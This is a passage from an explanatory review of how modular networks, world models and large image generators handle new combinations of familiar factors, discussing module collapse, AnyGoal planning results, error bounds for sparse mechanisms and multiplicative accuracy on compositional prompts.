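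Ordinary modular networks beat single ones, but often only by a small margin. The main reason was that training did not find the right division of work. Some modules went unused while others handled several rules, a problem known as collapse. One of the study's measures of it is

$$C = 1 - R \times (\text{share of use of the least used module}),$$

where $R$ is the number of modules. With four modules, equal use gives $C = 0$. If the least used module handles only 10% of the work, $C$ is 0.6, and if it does nothing, $C$ is 1. Collapse got worse as the number of rules increased, and telling the network to choose modules by the label reduced it only slightly.

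This is good evidence that the right modules help and that ordinary training may not find them. A single network could have represented everything the perfectly specialised one did, so the difference came from what each network learned. Poor specialisation also makes it harder to change one mechanism separately. If one module handles both $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $y = x_1 - 3x_2$, replacing it to update the first rule would also disturb the second.

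The experiments used very simple rules, unlimited data and untuned training settings. Tuning, or a penalty that encourages even use of the modules, might have reduced the collapse. Mittal and colleagues recommend adding such constraints. The problem is probably harder in image generators, because the network gets no label for which mechanism to apply.

### World models in new tasks

AnyGoal is a more recent test of familiar parts in new combinations. Nam and colleagues trained world models on one task and tested them on others with the same physics. This is a careful test of recombination because they compared each physical factor in the new task with the training data. They checked the range of values, their distance from the average and how common they were, and at least 95% of the new values had to pass the second and third checks. They then measured how rare the full combinations of positions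 and actions had been in training.

They also proved that a model can reach zero training error without learning anything about the effects of actions. Suppose that during training, an agent at position 3 always moved right to position 4. A model that ignores the action and always predicts 4 is perfectly accurate on the training data. It also predicts 4 when the agent moves left, although the correct answer is 2. A picture of the agent at 4 would look normal, so it would not reveal the error.

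The table gives the percentage of successful plans for three of the models. The first received true positions, the second learned from images, and the third used image features from a large pretrained network:

| Task | True positions | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target (training task) | 92.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| Avoid the block | 100.0 | 27.3 | 11.3 |
| Place the block across the target | 70.7 | 46.0 | 40.7 |
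| Insert a peg (training task) | 74.0 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| Avoid the peg | 92.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Extract the peg | 16.7 | 6.0 | 11.3 |

The model given true positions easily avoided the block, so the two image-based models' failures on that task came at least partly from how they represented the images. Extracting the peg was hard for all three models.

A fourth model, also trained on images, succeeded in 84.7% of attempts to push the block and 85.3% of attempts to avoid it. Its training included an additional objective that encouraged it to represent changes the agent can control. It had no separate module for each mechanism, so a suitable objective can sometimes produce the results one might expect from a modular design. But the model placed the block across the target in only 32% of attempts.

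Lower prediction error did not always make planning more successful. In a two-room navigation task, one generative model's error fell to about 1% of its original value on a new route, yet its success rate fell from 90% to 73%. A small error can still make a plan fail if it affects a detail the plan depends on.

Relative changes in error can also mislead when models start with very different errors. When a robot had to grip a cube by its edges, errors rose about 940-fold and 1,030-fold in two models that received true positions, and fell by 42% in a third. Multiplying these changes by each model's error on the original task gives errors of about 0.053, 0.046 and 0.030 on the new task, which are much closer than the relative changes suggest. The third model appeared to improve mainly because its original error was already high.

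### When each mechanism has few inputs

Nam and colleagues make precise the earlier point that a new combination need not give any single mechanism an unfamiliar input. Their condition is that each variable in the next state depends on only a few of the current variables and actions. Let $u_k$ be the inputs that matter for variable $k$, and let $r$ be the current regime, such as free movement or contact:

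$$z_{k,\text{next}} = T_{k,r}(u_k).$$

If training has identified each mechanism $T_{k,r}$ with an error of at most $\epsilon_{k,r}$ on the inputs it covered, and the new task presents each mechanism only with covered inputs, then the total error is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_{k,r}^2}.$$

With three variables and errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the bound is 0.03, even if the full combination has never occurred before.

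A model needs far less data when each of its mechanisms depends on only a few variables. Suppose there are eight state variables and two action variables, each with ten possible values, which gives ten billion combinations. If each of the eight mechanisms depends on only three variables, it has 1,000 possible inputs, so within one regime the data need to cover only 8,000 local combinations. A single recording can contain many of these.

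The condition fits part of the AnyGoal results. For models that received true positions, tasks with contact were harder than tasks without it. When an agent moves freely, its next position depends on its current position and the action, but not on a distant block. When it pushes the block, the result depends on both positions, the block's rotation and the action, so many more combinations matter.

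But in one task where the robot moved without touching the cube, two of those models had errors 14 and 30 times as large as on the original task, although their plans succeeded more often. The errors may have grown because an ordinary network receives every variable and can learn to rely on irrelevant ones. Explicit modules could prevent this by restricting each mechanism's inputs. Nam and colleagues did not test such a model, and they present the condition only as an illustration. The condition also assumes that training has already found the right mechanisms and that the model can recognise the regime. These may be the hardest parts of the problem.

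### Does a large generator need explicit modules?

Large image generators do not have a separate module for each mechanism, yet they already produce many unusual combinations. For example, FLUX.1 gave objects a requested but unlikely colour in 36% of images before anyone altered its internal values. If larger models and data sets keep improving such results, building in modules may be unnecessary.

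Some of the experiments support this view. In the study by Schott and colleagues, networks pretrained on large image collections did better on average with the robot photographs than the same architectures without pretraining. Single networks also did well on Mittal's data when there were few rules. Montero and colleagues accept that a sufficiently rich training environment might let a network recombine familiar elements without disentangled representations.

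Low scores on complicated prompts do not necessarily show that a model fails to handle concepts independently. *ConceptMix* (2024) found that text-to-image models did worse as prompts combined more familiar concepts. But if a model gets each concept right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all six concepts in a prompt right only 53% of the time. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied diffusion models on a synthetic task and concluded, in the words of their title, that compositional abilities "emerge multiplicatively".

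Such a relation could also make progress look sudden. If accuracy on each of three concepts rises from 60% to 95%, accuracy on all three together rises from 22% to 86%. A test should therefore report accuracy for single concepts too. A model has a specific problem with combining concepts only if its accuracy on the combination is lower than the product of its accuracies on the single concepts. Montero's VAEs seem to have this problem, since they could draw squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but not squares on the right.

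A large generator may succeed because its training data already include the combination or something very close to it. Montero's first two tests both used combinations absent from training, but models succeeded only when close neighbours were present. To rule out this explanation for a large generator's success, researchers would have to search its training data or retrain it without the relevant images.

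Some users only need training data that cover the combinations they care about. A collection of photographs from many countries, for example, may include cows on sand as well as cows on grass, so the generator does not need to extrapolate. But the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of factors, which makes them harder to cover. DINO-WM's poor results on avoiding the block also suggest that a large pretrained image network does not make up for gaps in the data about actions.

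Another possibility is that large generators have formed modules without being designed to. The channels for hair in VAEs and the feature for redness in FLUX.1 are partial evidence, as is the fact that Schott's networks tend to misjudge one factor while getting the rest right. If so, modularity could still explain why large generators succeed, even though designers don't have to impose it. Conversely, Mittal's networks with built-in modules often failed to specialise. To settle the matter, researchers would need to measure modularity in generators of different sizes and test whether the more modular ones handle new combinations better.

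Some researchers still prefer to build structure into the network. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) represents an object as a set of explicit pairs, such as "colour: yellow" and "shape: triangle", so a network can find the yellow object and then look up its shape. The paper focuses on factors that interact, which existing approaches handle poorly, and describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as still unclear.

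A plausible image may not be a correct prediction. In Montero's experiments, the neat shape that replaced a missing square looked better than a blob but was just as wrong. The weather station in the earlier counterfactual example would have had 50 days of snow at a lower temperature, but a generator could produce a convincing photograph of it in snow without any information about whether there would be 45 snowy days or 50. Unusual pictures from large generators are therefore evidence that they can combine concepts, but much weaker evidence that they can predict a changed environment.

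Even the controlled experiments provide little evidence about that kind of prediction. The squares followed the same rule when they moved to the right, and the physics of AnyGoal stayed the same in every task. The simulations by Wang, Priye and colleagues did change the physics, but their networks were small. Comparing a large ordinary generator with a modular one would address the dispute much more directly if both had the same data and information and only one mechanism changed.
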